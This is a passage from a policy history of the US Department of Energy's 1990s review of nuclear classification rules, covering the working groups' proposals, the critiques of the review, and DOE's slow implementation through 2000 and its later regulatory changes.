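The programme had a single classification guide of about 600 topics, so it was practical to check every one. The Knolls and Bettis laboratories separately assessed every topic and compared their assessments with the existing guide. They then exchanged results and met in a series of conferences until they agreed. The programme's headquarters independently carried out a similar review. Its division directors then compared the two sets of proposed changes, debated the differences until they agreed on each item, and sent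 the results to the director for the final decision.

The programme proposed releasing or lowering the secrecy level of 21 items, on subjects such as ship design, metallurgy and reactor servicing. If each item corresponds to one topic, the proposals covered about 3.5 per cent of the programme's guide.

The advantage of this method is that people commit to an answer before they hear what others think. In an ordinary meeting, a senior designer who speaks first can settle a question that others would have answered differently. When two laboratories judge the same topic separately, a disagreement shows that the topic needs discussion, and may also show that its wording is unclear. DOE's account of the naval review gives no figure for how often the laboratories first disagreed. That figure would have been useful, because if specialists often disagreed about a topic, the thousands of people who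 marked documents probably did too.

But the method cannot correct a mistake that everyone shares. Both laboratories and the headquarters belonged to one programme, with the same mission and director. If they all overestimated the value of a fact to a foreign navy, their separate judgements would have repeated the error. Working through all the topics twice would also have been much harder for Narath's group, which had a year to review about 50 guides. It could have tried the method on a sample, perhaps the topics where its working groups already overlapped.

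### Insiders and outsiders

Critics of the review's design objected most often to its membership. One commenter wrote that "the fox is guarding the chickens", and another that the team seemed limited to those with the largest stake in keeping documents secret. Several people asked DOE to put private citizens in the working groups.

There were good reasons to rely on insiders. Someone who does not know the secrets has difficulty judging how much a single fact would reveal. For example, DOE had classified some seemingly harmless figures for the amount of material passing through a plant because an adversary might use them to estimate the contents of weapons. Only people who knew the designs could say how much those estimates would reveal. Insiders also knew which rules obstructed their own work, and some had reason to want fewer secrets. The group reported, for instance, that secrecy about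 which materials particular sites had used greatly complicated waste disposal.

DOE set up Meserve's panel of outside advisers in 1996, after the draft appeared. The panel was impressed by the effort and recommended prompt action, but wrote that it had neither the opportunity nor the expertise to re-examine the group's technical conclusions. Its endorsement is therefore weak evidence that the group drew the lines between classified and unclassified information in the right places, especially since Narath was a member of the panel.

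The argument for including outsiders holds even if everyone acted in good faith. People who have spent their careers protecting information may overrate its importance. They also tend to share assumptions, so 90 people from closely connected organisations provide far fewer than 90 independent opinions. Weapon designers also have no special skill in judging the public's need for environmental and health information, a need that the group's principles took into account.

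Most members of Narath's group worked permanently inside the weapons complex. Tolman's committee, which carried out the 1946 review, also consisted of insiders, but they were university scientists on wartime work, whose careers in open research gave them a personal interest in publication.

As a remedy, the National Research Council's committee proposed in July 1995 that the Secretary appoint an Information Policy Advisory Board of experienced outside experts who would represent the main interests affected by DOE's secrecy rules. The board would begin by giving Narath's review systematic outside advice, and would later advise on important classification decisions and on which documents to review first. The Council also said that DOE should give suitable clearances to members of the public who took part in document reviews, so that their advice would be informed.

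Clearances let outsiders see the information they are asked to judge, which addresses the main objection to including them. A historian or an environmental scientist with a clearance could have joined a working group, asked its members to name the adversary and the harm, and recorded a dissent if the answer was vague. This person would still have relied on the designers for technical facts, and might eventually have come to share the designers' outlook. But having to persuade an outsider would have tested whether the group was making the "explainable judgments" that its main principle demanded.

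The committee's proposal came too late to affect the working groups' membership, because the groups had begun in May. DOE could have addressed membership earlier, since fourteen months passed between O'Leary's announcement of the review in December 1993 and Curtis's letter to Narath, and some academic scientists already held clearances.

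## Where the review proposed to move the lines

Narath's group proposed that the Department of Energy (DOE) release 62 of the thousands of topics in its guides and protect another 137 more strictly. The changes varied widely by field, according to a summary DOE published. The group proposed hardly any change to the rules on weapon design, because its "overwhelming conclusion" was that DOE should keep protecting the information a country needs to acquire or improve a nuclear weapon. But it thought that only a few items in the production of nuclear materials still warranted protection.

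A single topic can keep thousands of documents secret, so the number of topics is a poor measure of the effect of these proposals. Some of the proposals with the widest reach concerned minor facts that appeared in many documents.

### Weapon design and weapon science

The general principles of nuclear weapons were already public, and the group wanted the details to stay secret. On design, it mainly proposed releasing the fact that weapons in general, or in some cases a specific weapon, contain a particular material. It judged the risk small as long as DOE kept secret how designers used the materials, even if outsiders could estimate average quantities from the amounts that passed through a plant.

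The science behind the designs needed more detailed rules, including rules for codes, the computer programs that solve the equations describing a physical system. DOE had written its rules on codes when only weapon designers had very large computers and the skill to write elaborate simulations. By the mid-1990s many research centres could do comparable work, and researchers without clearances could help the laboratories improve and check their methods. The group proposed to keep every already classified code secret, but to classify a new one only if it contained weapon design information or classified data on materials, used methods specific to weapons, or had been adjusted to match the results of nuclear tests or other classified experiments. A powerful new program for general physics would therefore be public.

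The group proposed using atomic number, the number of protons in an atom's nucleus, to decide which data on materials should be secret. Weapon scientists need to know a material's equation of state, which relates its density, pressure and temperature, in extreme conditions. The group wanted DOE to keep equations of state secret for elements with atomic numbers above 89, which include uranium (92) and plutonium (94), and to treat them as unclassified for all other elements. It used the same boundary for opacity, a measure of how strongly a material blocks radiation, but under its proposal DOE could classify opacity data on the heavy elements only at temperatures higher than laboratory experiments could reach.

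The review proposed exceptions to protect what the laboratories had learned from testing. Classified data already used in weapon calculations would stay secret regardless of the element, because they might incorporate results of classified experiments. An analysis would also be secret if it used public data to work out values on the secret side of the boundary.

The United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons, so the laboratories would rely more on small experiments. The group proposed to judge these by how closely the apparatus "resembles" a nuclear weapon. An experiment would be unclassified if it differed significantly from a weapon in size, shape, material or source of energy, unless someone could learn about a weapon design from the experiment's proportions.

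A working group led by James Wright of Sandia reviewed weaponization, which covers safety and reliability. The Department of Energy's *Report of the Weaponization and Weapons Production and Military Use Working Group* (1997) includes several dissents, which are rare in the published record of the review. One dissent concerned a component that transmits radio signals during test flights. Wright's group argued that DOE could not protect a frequency that other countries could intercept. Lieutenant Colonel Edward Saunders, the member from the Defense Nuclear Agency, replied that the group was assuming too much about the listening equipment of developing countries, and that secrecy would at least delay them.

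Saunders had a point, because the review's general principles were aimed mainly at proliferators and terrorists rather than at the Soviet Union, which had been best equipped to listen. But Wright's group also argued that the weapon would still work if an adversary knew the frequency and tried to interfere. If so, release was defensible even though secrecy would have caused some delay.

Narath's group separated the military's requirements for reliability and resistance to nearby nuclear explosions from engineers' assessments of those qualities. DOE and the Department of Defense could consider releasing the requirements case by case. The assessments would stay secret because a shortfall might show an adversary a weakness.

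Most weaponization topics were Formerly Restricted Data. The group wanted Congress to make this category unnecessary. DOE and the Department of Defense would sort its topics into Restricted Data and National Security Information, and the Department of Defense would then decide on matters of military use without DOE's agreement.

### Producing nuclear materials

Much of the technology for producing nuclear materials was widely available by the 1990s. For uranium enrichment, which raises the proportion of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, the group wanted DOE to keep protecting "core technologies", the key features that make a process practical or efficient. Most of the enrichment guides were classified, so the public could not see what DOE was protecting or why. The group asked DOE to publish unclassified definitions of the core technologies.

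In the Department of Energy's *Report of the Nuclear Materials Production Working Group* (1997), a group chaired by Paul Cunningham of Los Alamos praised a threshold that DOE already used. DOE left new enrichment concepts and small experiments unclassified until there was evidence that a method could produce "practical" quantities, meaning at least one critical mass (the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction) in about a year. Scientists could therefore do basic research on isotopes in the open. DOE also avoided classifying unproven inventions, which would have lent them credibility.

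The group found the rules on processing tritium much less satisfactory. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen used in both nuclear weapons and fusion experiments. At the weapons sites, DOE classified virtually all information about processing it. But the national laboratories had written special guides for fusion research that left much of the same information unclassified, and scientists published it. Designers of ITER, a planned international fusion reactor, had asked for data on large-scale processing, and DOE's rules had often delayed or restricted what they received. Cunningham's group proposed to release everything about tritium processing except details of weapon components and of certain advanced ways of producing tritium.

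Narath's group also proposed to limit the marking for Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information to safeguards and physical security, which it estimated would cut the number of marked documents by 80 per cent. It thought DOE should classify anything else that national security required it to withhold. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission had released the technology for extracting plutonium from reactor fuel, but DOE had begun using the marking to restrict improvements to it. The group thought that these restrictions mostly did little to prevent proliferation, and that some kept cleanup technology from people who could use it. The marking was also weak protection, since foreign employees of a government subcontractor could see the information in order to bid for a contract.

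### The link between a material and a site

The review's best-documented change concerned facts that sound trivial, such as a certain plant's use of a certain material. Even if the material was an ordinary commercial product, DOE in a few cases classified its link with the weapons programme or with a particular site, to keep an adversary from inferring something about how the weapons worked.

In an invented example, a classification guide makes it Confidential that Alder Plant used a coating called K. Clerks at the plant bought K, workers handled it, and some of it went down the drains. Decades later, an engineer's groundwater report lists 60 substances, including K. A derivative classifier has to mark the whole report Confidential, including the other 59 results. The shipping papers for the waste and the workers' exposure records are marked Confidential too. The state official who supervises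 the cleanup has no clearance and cannot read any of these documents, although everyone has followed the rules.

The waste itself was also a problem. The guides set no minimum concentration for these materials, so waste with only a trace of K would be classified, and DOE had to maintain special burial grounds for classified waste. As laboratories bought more sensitive instruments, they could find K in drums that had previously passed as ordinary waste, so the rule covered more waste even though its wording had not changed.

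Cunningham's group considered releasing all such links at once. It consulted weapon designers at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, who were concerned that, for certain materials, just knowing of the link to the weapons programme could reveal key aspects of a design. The group replied that waste is a poor source of intelligence because it contains many different substances, and identifying a trace of the sensitive one would take far more effort than the information was worth. In the extreme case, an analyst would need to know what to look for and would learn little more than that it was there.

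This reply is convincing for traces in waste, but the rule the group then proposed was much broader. DOE would no longer classify the "simple association" of any material with the weapons programme or with a specific site, at any concentration. The designers had objected to revealing the link itself, which an adversary could learn from a press release as easily as from a waste drum. An argument about traces does not address that objection, though it would support a rule that ignored concentrations below a set threshold. As a safeguard, further discussion of certain materials would remain classified under the group's proposal.

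The strongest argument for the broad rule is that people could apply it. A concentration threshold would work for a drum with a laboratory result attached, but not for a purchase order or an exposure record, which contains no concentration. Under the broad rule, a classifier only has to check whether a document reveals more than the fact that the plant used the material.

In the invented case, the groundwater report, the shipping papers and the exposure records would become unclassified, unless they contained some other secret. DOE could tell the state official about K and bury the drums with other waste of the same kind. A report on what K does in a weapon would stay secret. Someone would still have to read each old document before DOE could release it.

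At the Hanford plant in Washington State, which made plutonium for weapons, keeping one fact secret had already kept many pages secret. According to the Department of Energy's *Openness Press Conference Fact Sheets* (1997), officials in the early days of the Atomic Energy Commission had classified most documents. Many of the Hanford papers were secret because readers could have used them to estimate how much plutonium the plant had produced. Once DOE had released the production figure, it could release the papers, and a few years later, in December 1997, it published more than 270,000 pages. They included a 1957 data book that gave the number of pupils in local schools, and a 1962 study of whether to build a lake for contaminated water instead of discharging it into the Columbia River.

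Wright's group concluded more generally that classified associations were costly, hard to maintain and sometimes ineffective, and that they could give a false sense of security. To protect one fact, DOE sometimes had to classify others, such as an expert's visit to a particular facility, or disguise an item in a budget. The group recommended that DOE discourage the use of classified associations as far as possible.

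Cunningham's group proposed a "keystone approach" instead, under which DOE would classify only the minimum of key information. A keystone is the essential fact that a group of topics exists to protect, so the approach depends on choosing the right fact. For one electrical component, DOE had released almost everything except one part of the design, which it kept secret as the keystone. Wright's group concluded that this part had never been an effective keystone and did not need protection.

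### Hazardous materials and maximum figures

Some weapons contain hazardous materials besides uranium and plutonium, and DOE often classified their presence or quantity because either might reveal a sensitive design feature. This secrecy conflicted with the rule that carriers on public roads normally have to identify hazardous cargo. DOE had an exemption for complete weapons but not for components, test assemblies or training models. Specialists cleaning up a plant could also need a list of the materials used there.

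The group concluded that adversaries would gain little from learning which hazardous materials a weapon contained, and in most cases little from learning how much. It wanted DOE to release both where it could, but to keep protecting the reason for using a material where necessary. If an exact quantity needed protection, as with plutonium, DOE could publish a "not to exceed" figure. Emergency planners can use that figure to work out the worst consequences of an accident without knowing the true amount.

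DOE already used this method for radiation. Sailors often work and sleep close to nuclear weapons, and the rules let DOE publish one maximum dose at a given distance from a weapon. More detailed figures were secret because they could show how the warhead was arranged. Narath's group thought that DOE could release these figures for a particular weapon once the arrangement itself became unclassified, but not before. A rule written this way is useful because officials know which later decision should make them return to the topic.

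### Retired reactors, surplus material and tritium

The Army Nuclear Power Program had developed small and medium-sized power plants for remote places. None was still in use or under development by the 1990s, and most of the information about them was already public. DOE had held back the rest because it might reveal something about military missions or naval propulsion. The review's working group on military reactors concluded that the information was no longer likely to reveal anything about either, and Narath's group recommended releasing everything about the programme.

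The review was more cautious about space reactors, because some of that technology could still give a military advantage. It also proposed that when the armed forces used unclassified technology for a classified purpose, the purpose should be secret but the power source should not, so that civilian engineers could go on using the technology.

The review's argument about uranium and plutonium stocks was mainly historical. In the 1940s these materials were so scarce that their quantities were among the country's most closely guarded secrets. To prevent anyone from estimating them, officials also classified reactor power levels, unit costs and production plans, so the public could not properly debate the health effects of the plants or the need for new ones. By the 1990s the United States had a very large surplus, and Narath's group concluded that DOE no longer had reason to classify the surplus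 quantities. DOE had already published its inventories at most sites in a single release, and Cunningham's group wanted it to publish regular updates. Narath's group left the number of weapons in the stockpile to the Department of Defense.

Tritium stocks were the main exception to this trend. The government originally classified their size to protect the idea of boosting, which means using tritium to increase the power of a weapon. After it released the idea, it kept the quantities secret because officials feared that other countries could use them to estimate the average amount in each weapon and so need fewer tests.

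Cunningham's group recommended releasing the production history and figures for current stocks. People who lived near the plants could then compare annual production with records of leaks and worker exposure. The United States could also show that it would have to cut the number of boosted weapons if it did not resume production. The group found that DOE had no reason of its own to protect the production history, though it thought the Department of Defense might have one.

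The steering group disagreed. It accepted that the country had far more tritium than it needed, but half of any stock decays in about 12 years. The United States had made none since 1988, so roughly two fifths of its stock from that year was gone by January 1997. DOE was pursuing two ways to make more. If both failed, the American deterrent could slowly develop a weakness, and the steering group was "not comfortable" recommending release for now.

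The steering group's reason was new, but it meets the test in the review's main principle because it identifies a harm and a way disclosure could contribute to it. It is weaker than it looks, though, because DOE had already published the date by which it expected to need new tritium, so other countries knew roughly when a shortage might begin. Knowing the size of the stock would have let them work out how many weapons the United States planned to keep, which is a more persuasive reason for secrecy. The steering group's reason would also stop applying once DOE had a reliable new source, but the group's published recommendation set no date or event for reconsidering the topic.

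### How easily a reader can apply each line

The group proposed several types of rules, which differ in how much a person marking documents has to know. This matters because thousands of people had to apply the rules, and most had not taken part in the review.

| Type of line | Example | What the reader has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical threshold | Equations of state are secret above atomic number 89 | Which element the data describe |
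| Association | The link between a material and a site is no longer secret, but the material's use in a weapon may be | Which links the guide lists |
| Upper bound | The exact quantity is secret, but a "not to exceed" figure is public | Which figure DOE has approved |
| Resemblance to a protected object | An experiment is public if it differs significantly from a weapon | What the weapon is like |
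| Derivation from protected data | A new code is secret if its authors adjusted it to match nuclear tests | Where the numbers came from |

A numerical threshold is the easiest to apply, and two classifiers who read the same table should reach the same answer. But a fixed number can become outdated. The opacity rule avoids this by setting the line at the highest temperature that laboratory experiments can reach, so the line moves as laboratories improve. But a classifier then has to know the current limit, which changes from year to year.

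Associations are harder to recognise because the two halves of a secret may be 30 pages apart, or in different documents that nobody reads together. Narath's group ran into a version of this problem when it proposed that authors mark the classification of each part of a document, and warned that a collection of parts may need its own classification. If the guide lists the secret links, a careful reader can find most of them, but can't check every document that somebody else might combine with the one being marked.

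Wright's group proposed releasing the identity of hazardous materials below a certain weight, with the published limit given as "xx pounds". The official who chooses such an upper bound does most of the work, since a reader then only has to compare two numbers. If the official always added 10 per cent to the true quantity, anyone who learned this could calculate the true quantity from the published figure. A single generous figure for many weapons is safer but less useful to emergency planners.

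Resemblance is the hardest test, because a reader who has never seen the protected object cannot apply it. Even people with clearance may disagree about which differences are "significant". Wright's group proposed a similar test for simulators, machines that reproduce one effect of a nuclear explosion so that engineers can test equipment against it. The old rule classified any substantial breakthrough in simulators until officials had evaluated it. Under the proposed rule, DOE would classify a breakthrough only after deciding that the machine's output closely approximated that of a weapon. This would remove needless secrecy during the evaluation, but a sensitive breakthrough could become public before anyone had examined it.

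A later reader can almost never tell how data were derived, because a table of numbers looks the same whether the author calculated it from theory or corrected it with test results. The author, who knows the origin of the data, therefore has to record it when writing the document. The same problem complicates the threshold at atomic number 89, because classified data from weapon calculations stay secret for every element. A reader with an old table on iron, which is well below the threshold, still has to find out who used it.

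The review's proposals on safeguards and security would have made the reader's task even harder. Narath's group found the existing rules too uniform and wanted each site to set its own levels of secrecy by assessing its own risks. A site might need to classify information about a weak barrier but not about a strong one. This would match protection to risk, but the same kind of fact could then be classified at one site and not at another, as Cunningham's group had found with tritium processing. Narath's group suggested putting a decision chart in the guides, which would at least standardise the questions that officials asked.

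### What outsiders cannot check

DOE published the reports on materials production and military reactors, and most of the report on weaponization. Its *Report of the Military Reactors Working Group* (1997) has sections on the factors for and against classification. DOE withheld its *Report of the Weapon Design Working Group* (1997) and *Report of the Weapon Science Working Group* (1997), so outsiders can read that the line for data on materials falls at atomic number 89, but not the full argument for putting it there. DOE also withheld the *Report of the Safeguards and Security Working Group* (1997), which it marked for official use only.

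Some secrecy about the 62 topics was unavoidable at that stage, because a proposal to declassify information usually has to mention it, and the information stays classified until DOE acts. But without the list of topics, readers cannot tell which parts of the published summaries correspond to them. The weaponization report has a table of recommendations on 29 subjects. The recommendation is missing for three, and one of those subjects is listed only as "[Classified Subject]". Readers also cannot tell how many of the other 26 recommendations the steering group accepted.

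In 1995 the National Academies advised DOE to announce, after the review, which areas of information it believed no longer needed protection as Restricted Data. In December 1997 DOE released selected examples from what it described as "approximately 70 declassification areas" and said it would announce the specific releases after issuing new guides. It did not explain how the 62 topics had become about 70 areas.

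## What became of the recommendations by 2000

On 22 December 1997, DOE and the Department of Defense issued a joint statement on what they would do with the recommendations of Narath's group. According to DOE, the nuclear weapons programme had never before made so many changes to its secrecy rules at once. DOE had to write the changes into its guides before they could take effect.

In its annual report for 2000, the Department of Energy listed how far it had got with the proposals for release:

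| Status at the end of 2000 | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completely implemented | 45 | 62.5% |
| New guidance approved, revised guides in publication | 18 | 25.0% |
| Still under review by several agencies | 5 | 6.9% |
| Cancelled or removed | 4 | 5.6% |
| Total | 72 | 100% |

Almost four years after the date of the final report, DOE had approved 63 of the 72 items but had finished the work on fewer than two thirds. In early 1996 it had expected implementation to take about a year. Most of the approvals seem to have come early, since DOE attributed a sharp rise in its releases in 1998 to the review and approved only three more items in 2000. It did not explain why it had cancelled or removed four of the items.

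Narath's group proposed 62 topics for release, but DOE announced about 70 areas in December 1997. Its annual report for 1999 gave the total as 73, which DOE corrected to 72 a year later. DOE did not explain the difference. It may have split some topics when it wrote the new guidance, or added others during discussions with other agencies, but its published reports support neither explanation. Because the list of 62 is classified, outsiders cannot check whether all of its topics are among the 72.

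### Where the time went

One of the three items approved in 2000 can be traced through most of the process. It was already public that some weapons contain uranium of intermediate enrichment, but its general location in a weapon was secret. In the January 1997 report, Narath's group recommended declassifying the location for unspecified weapons because this would make old weapons easier to take apart. DOE and the Department of Defense reached their general agreement eleven months later. In December 2000, DOE approved what appears to be the same change, declassifying the presence of enriched uranium of any grade in a particular part of unspecified weapons.

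Even then, the people dismantling the weapons needed a revised guide before they could rely on the change. A change approved in the last month of the year was probably among the 18 items whose guides were still being published. After that, DOE might also have to revise the programme and local guides that its classifiers used every day.

Negotiation and drafting both evidently took time, but DOE did not publish how it divided the three years between them. In December 1997 it had described the work between agencies as complete, yet five items were still under review three years later. During 2000 it issued new guides in five areas and revised existing ones in another 14 because policy had changed. These included the guides on weapon science and on weapon production and military use, both of which Narath's group had reviewed. Laws that Congress passed in 1998 and 1999 to prevent accidental releases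 of nuclear secrets also gave the classification office new work.

Outside advisers had warned DOE about these delays. The lawyer Richard Meserve led the Openness Advisory Panel, a 12-member group under the Secretary of Energy's advisory board. Its August 1997 report, *Responsible Openness*, urged DOE to revise the guides for every item on which the agencies already agreed. The panel reasoned that a new policy would bring no benefit until the guides changed, and that with about 850 guides to revise, DOE should start at once. It also wanted DOE to settle the disputed items, since Narath's group had already done the factual work.

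The Panel was also concerned about funding. Headquarters made the policy, but field offices and contractors did most of the work and usually charged it to overhead. The Panel therefore called an order from headquarters to review documents an "unfunded mandate". Only a few field offices had found enough money to begin a large review of their old papers in earnest. At headquarters, the number of people authorised to declassify Restricted Data had fallen from 35 to 26, and the number trained to review National Security Information from 35 to 18. These people reviewed documents, not guides, but work on local guides presumably had to be funded from the same limited overhead.

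The count of completed items measures changes to rules, which do not by themselves release any documents. In fiscal year 2000, DOE reviewed about 2.5 million pages and declassified, or confirmed as unclassified, about 1.8 million of them. At that rate, it would take about 110 years to review the 280 million classified pages, including copies, that DOE estimated it held in 1995.

DOE sometimes did not know how many pages it had to review. In a lawsuit over radioactive releases from its Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, it estimated in December 1995 that one request would require reviewing 11,000 pages. By February it had raised the estimate to 670,000. The Panel reported that the review cost millions of dollars, and that the plaintiffs eventually agreed it was largely a waste because the little DOE could release had low relevance.

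DOE's records also do not show whether the releases did harm or good. DOE could have measured some benefits, such as cheaper waste disposal or faster replies to state regulators, but its annual report gives no such figures. Harm would have been much harder to detect, because a country that had learned something useful would have no reason to reveal it. The 45 completed items are good evidence that DOE carried out most of what it had agreed to, though slowly, but they provide little evidence about whether Narath's group was right about what should stay classified.

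### The six general recommendations

Narath's group also made six recommendations about the system as a whole. Three needed an act of Congress.

| Recommendation | Who had to act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| End "born classified" by limiting Restricted Data to data the Secretary of Energy designates | Congress | The old definition was still in force in December 2000 |
| Let the Secretary reclassify released topics | Congress | Congress later allowed only a more limited change |
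| End the category of Formerly Restricted Data | Congress and both departments | The category was still in the law in November 2025 |
| Mark the classification of each portion of new documents | DOE | Not among the directives DOE revised in 2000 |
| Limit Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information to safeguards and physical security | DOE | DOE revised its order in June 2000 but made few changes of substance |
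| Protect 137 topics more strictly | DOE and the Department of Defense | One upgrade and a narrower plan by December 2000 |

To end "born classified", the group proposed adding six words to the Atomic Energy Act, so that Restricted Data would mean "all data designated by the Secretary of Energy" on the listed subjects. It argued that the old definition had suited the 1950s, when nobody knew where nuclear research would lead, but that four decades later extensive guides specified what was secret and the automatic rule mainly encouraged people to classify too much. The best argument for keeping the rule is that guides cover only what their writers have thought of. Under the group's wording, a scientist who discovered something new and dangerous could lawfully publish it before the Secretary designated it.

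The Panel supported the amendment, but only "at an appropriate time". The definition of Restricted Data still read "all data concerning" the listed subjects when DOE and the Department of Defense quoted it in December 2000. DOE's revised regulation, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), still listed Restricted Data as information classified by the Act itself.

The group wanted the power to reclassify in order to overcome what it called "timidity in the declassification process", since officials who can never undo a release have good reason to refuse it. The power would have been less useful than this suggests, because reclassifying a published document does not remove the copies other countries have already made. It would mainly have helped DOE to withhold later, more detailed work on the same subject. DOE's account of the changes to the Act up to 2018 mentions only a power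 to return certain information, including Formerly Restricted Data, to the Restricted Data category. That is a much smaller step, because Formerly Restricted Data was never open to the public.

The group thought Formerly Restricted Data differed little from National Security Information, apart from the slow joint decisions it required and the special rules for sharing it with other countries. The two departments could have sorted its topics into the other categories themselves, but only Congress could lift the sharing rules. As of November 2025, the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* still directs the two departments to move data on the military use of weapons out of Restricted Data by joint decision.

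The number of categories has even grown. In 2010 the government gave the name "Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information" to data on other countries' nuclear programmes that officials move out of Restricted Data so that intelligence agencies can share it more easily. Such information previously had no special marking, so it could have lost its protection automatically with age. The new name solved that problem, but gave people who mark documents another category to learn.

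DOE could introduce portion marking, in which authors mark the classification of each part of a document, without Congress, and many other agencies already used it. Narath's group wanted DOE to start as it revised its guides. The Panel agreed and added that authors should put secrets in a separate annex where possible. DOE's annual report for 2000 has two items on internal directives, but neither concerns portion marking. By 2018, however, DOE's regulation allowed people who classify Restricted Data to take a marking from an earlier document only if that document had portion markings. If it had none, a classifier could copy its "Secret" marking without knowing which parts were secret.

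DOE changed its order on Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI) in June 2000. It abolished a preliminary stamp, "May Contain UCNI", which people had often misinterpreted and overused. It also emphasised that officials must check whether information is already widely available, for instance in a library or on the internet, before they mark it. These changes would reduce unnecessary markings, but DOE did not report that it had limited the category to safeguards and physical security, which the group had recommended.

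This recommendation was hard to carry out alone. The group had found that DOE was using the marking for some truly sensitive methods of processing uranium, which it wanted DOE to reclassify as Restricted Data. Without the power to reclassify them, DOE would have had to either keep the marking or give up the protection it provided. Late in 2000, DOE also began work on a department-wide programme for another unclassified marking, "Official Use Only". The group had considered both markings weak protection.

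### Stronger protection for the most sensitive information

The group's final recommendation was to protect 137 topics more strictly. It pointed out that Department of Defense staff could see most of this information after a check of government records, while DOE normally required a full background investigation. To tighten access, the group said, DOE could either create a special marking within Restricted Data, which other agencies would have to agree to recognise, or raise the topics to Top Secret. Top Secret procedures already existed but would be burdensome, particularly for computers.

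DOE's experts then worked through the joint guide to weapons policy, looking for keystones, and recommended stronger protection for about 65 of its topics. This figure is not directly comparable with 137, because the guide's topics are broad. One option was to make the information Top Secret, but scientists, classification staff and defence officials were concerned about the cost and the effect on their work. In August 2000 the two departments gave a new group three months to find an alternative.

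The result was the Department of Defense and Department of Energy's *Report of the Joint Policy Group for the Protection of Nuclear Weapons* (2000). The group surveyed how many people on the defence side had access to critical design information. Its preliminary figures add up to about 13,700 people, of whom about 3,600 had passed only the lesser check. A full investigation cost roughly $2,400 to $3,100 per person, so investigating those 3,600 would have cost around $10 million. The departments would also have had to upgrade the computers and networks that handled the information.

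The joint group rejected Top Secret, concluding that a narrower control would give better security at lower cost. DOE already divided Restricted Data on weapons into numbered "Sigma" categories by subject, so that people saw only what their work required. Two categories, on preventing the unauthorised use of weapons, already had extra controls. The group proposed another, Sigma 16, for documents that contain a complete set of design specifications or bring together enough design information to give comprehensive insight into American weapons. Readers would need a full investigation and have to be on a list of approved names, and a register would track each document from creation to destruction.

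The joint group proposed applying the extra protection to documents instead of topics. That makes the rule much easier to apply, since a clerk can recognise a final engineering drawing without judging how much it would help an adversary. Reports that combine information are harder to judge, so a permanent committee from both departments would decide which of them qualified. But someone could still put together much of the same information from several ordinary Secret documents outside Sigma 16.

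Sigma 16 was still a plan in December 2000, when senior officials sent it to the two Secretaries for approval. That month, DOE raised certain key weapon information from Confidential to Secret, as Narath's group had recommended. By then, DOE had completed 45 releases. Adding protection probably took longer because it requires clearances, registers and new equipment for everyone who handles the information, whereas a release mainly requires a decision and a new guide.

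### A regulation meant to last

On the day of the joint statement, Federico Peña, O'Leary's successor as Secretary of Energy, signed the regulation known as 10 CFR Part 1045. For decades DOE had run the secrecy system through internal orders, which it could change on its own. For this regulation, it published a draft and took comments for 60 days. The Panel praised the new procedure as a radical departure, because internal orders had given the public no explicit opportunity to take part or to go to court. Changing the regulation would also require a public process, and DOE wrote that the regulation was meant to ensure that the department "does not have the flexibility to abandon" openness.

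The regulation listed subjects that officials should presume to be classified and others that they should presume to be public. The public list included basic science, civilian power reactors, information solely about public health and safety, and the mere presence of a material at a DOE site. The last item generalized one of the review's proposals. DOE could depart from either list if it could justify doing so. It also had to publish an annual report and accept suggestions and complaints from anyone.

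In 2000 DOE departed from the presumptions twice, both times to release information that the review had proposed to declassify. One release concerned the principles of shielding against X-rays. DOE explained that private companies were already advertising their expertise on the subject on the internet, which outsiders can check. The other concerned the link between certain weapons and a type of plutonium component. DOE wrote only that this information would not significantly help another country develop or improve a nuclear weapon. It gave the same reason, word for word, for releasing the fact about enriched uranium and the locations of 99 old experiments in Nevada, so the public cannot tell from that reason how DOE weighed any of these cases.

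DOE received no suggestions or complaints from the public under the regulation in 2000, although it had recorded 768 comments during the review. The lack of response is only weak evidence that people were satisfied, because many probably did not know about the procedure. People who wanted particular documents were also better served by the Freedom of Information Act, under which DOE's classification office received 110 new requests that year.

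In 1997 DOE expected the outside Panel to keep monitoring how the department carried out the review's recommendations. But the Panel did not meet for 21 months before May 2000, a gap that covered most of the period in which DOE was rewriting its guides. When the Panel resumed under a new chair, the Secretary asked it to look at relations with communities near DOE's sites, and members visited three sites that summer.

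The Secretary abolished the Panel's parent board in 2006. DOE re-established the board in 2010 but not the Panel, and it deleted the section on the Panel when it revised Part 1045 in 2018. It also gave more detail on how to propose releases, to encourage the public to do so.

DOE kept the presumptions in 2018 and did not change the rule against using secrecy to hide mistakes or lawbreaking. It added a requirement to consider whether a release would assist terrorism, but removed the separate duty to justify departures from the presumptions. DOE argued that the presumptions were only a starting point, and that the director of its classification office would have to justify any exception anyway when applying the criteria. That is a reasonable description of how the director should work, but a justification kept in the director's files does not help the public, who had learned about the two departures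 in 2000 from the annual report.

DOE also dropped the annual report, because it had received only one request for a copy since 1997. That figure probably understates the interest, since anyone could read the report for 2000 on DOE's website without requesting a copy. A later list on DOE's *Openness Policy* page still offers the report for 2000, which suggests that DOE may have stopped publishing annual reports long before it removed the requirement.

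In 2018, DOE applied the safeguard it had described in 1997 by publishing its proposed changes and inviting comments. It received one relevant comment, about the deadline for appeals under the Freedom of Information Act.

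## Page audits and the return of tighter rules

While DOE was rewriting its guides to release more nuclear information, other agencies were releasing some by accident. The State Department, the armed services and several civilian departments had collected papers about nuclear weapons since the 1940s. Under President Clinton's 1995 order, historical records would normally be declassified automatically after 25 years. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006), agencies declassified more than a billion pages in about a decade under the order, almost four times as many as in the previous 15 years.

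### Why Congress acted

The Information Security Oversight Office, which monitors classification across the government, explained that the order did not require agencies to read a record before declassifying it, and that nobody had expected the process to be free of errors. Agencies could exempt their most sensitive files, and age would often reduce the harm from anything released by mistake.

This approach did not suit nuclear information, because the order did not apply to Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data, and both turned up in the same boxes as ordinary diplomatic and military papers. DOE told the office that other agencies had declassified some collections in bulk, without review, even though the collections contained documents with classification markings.

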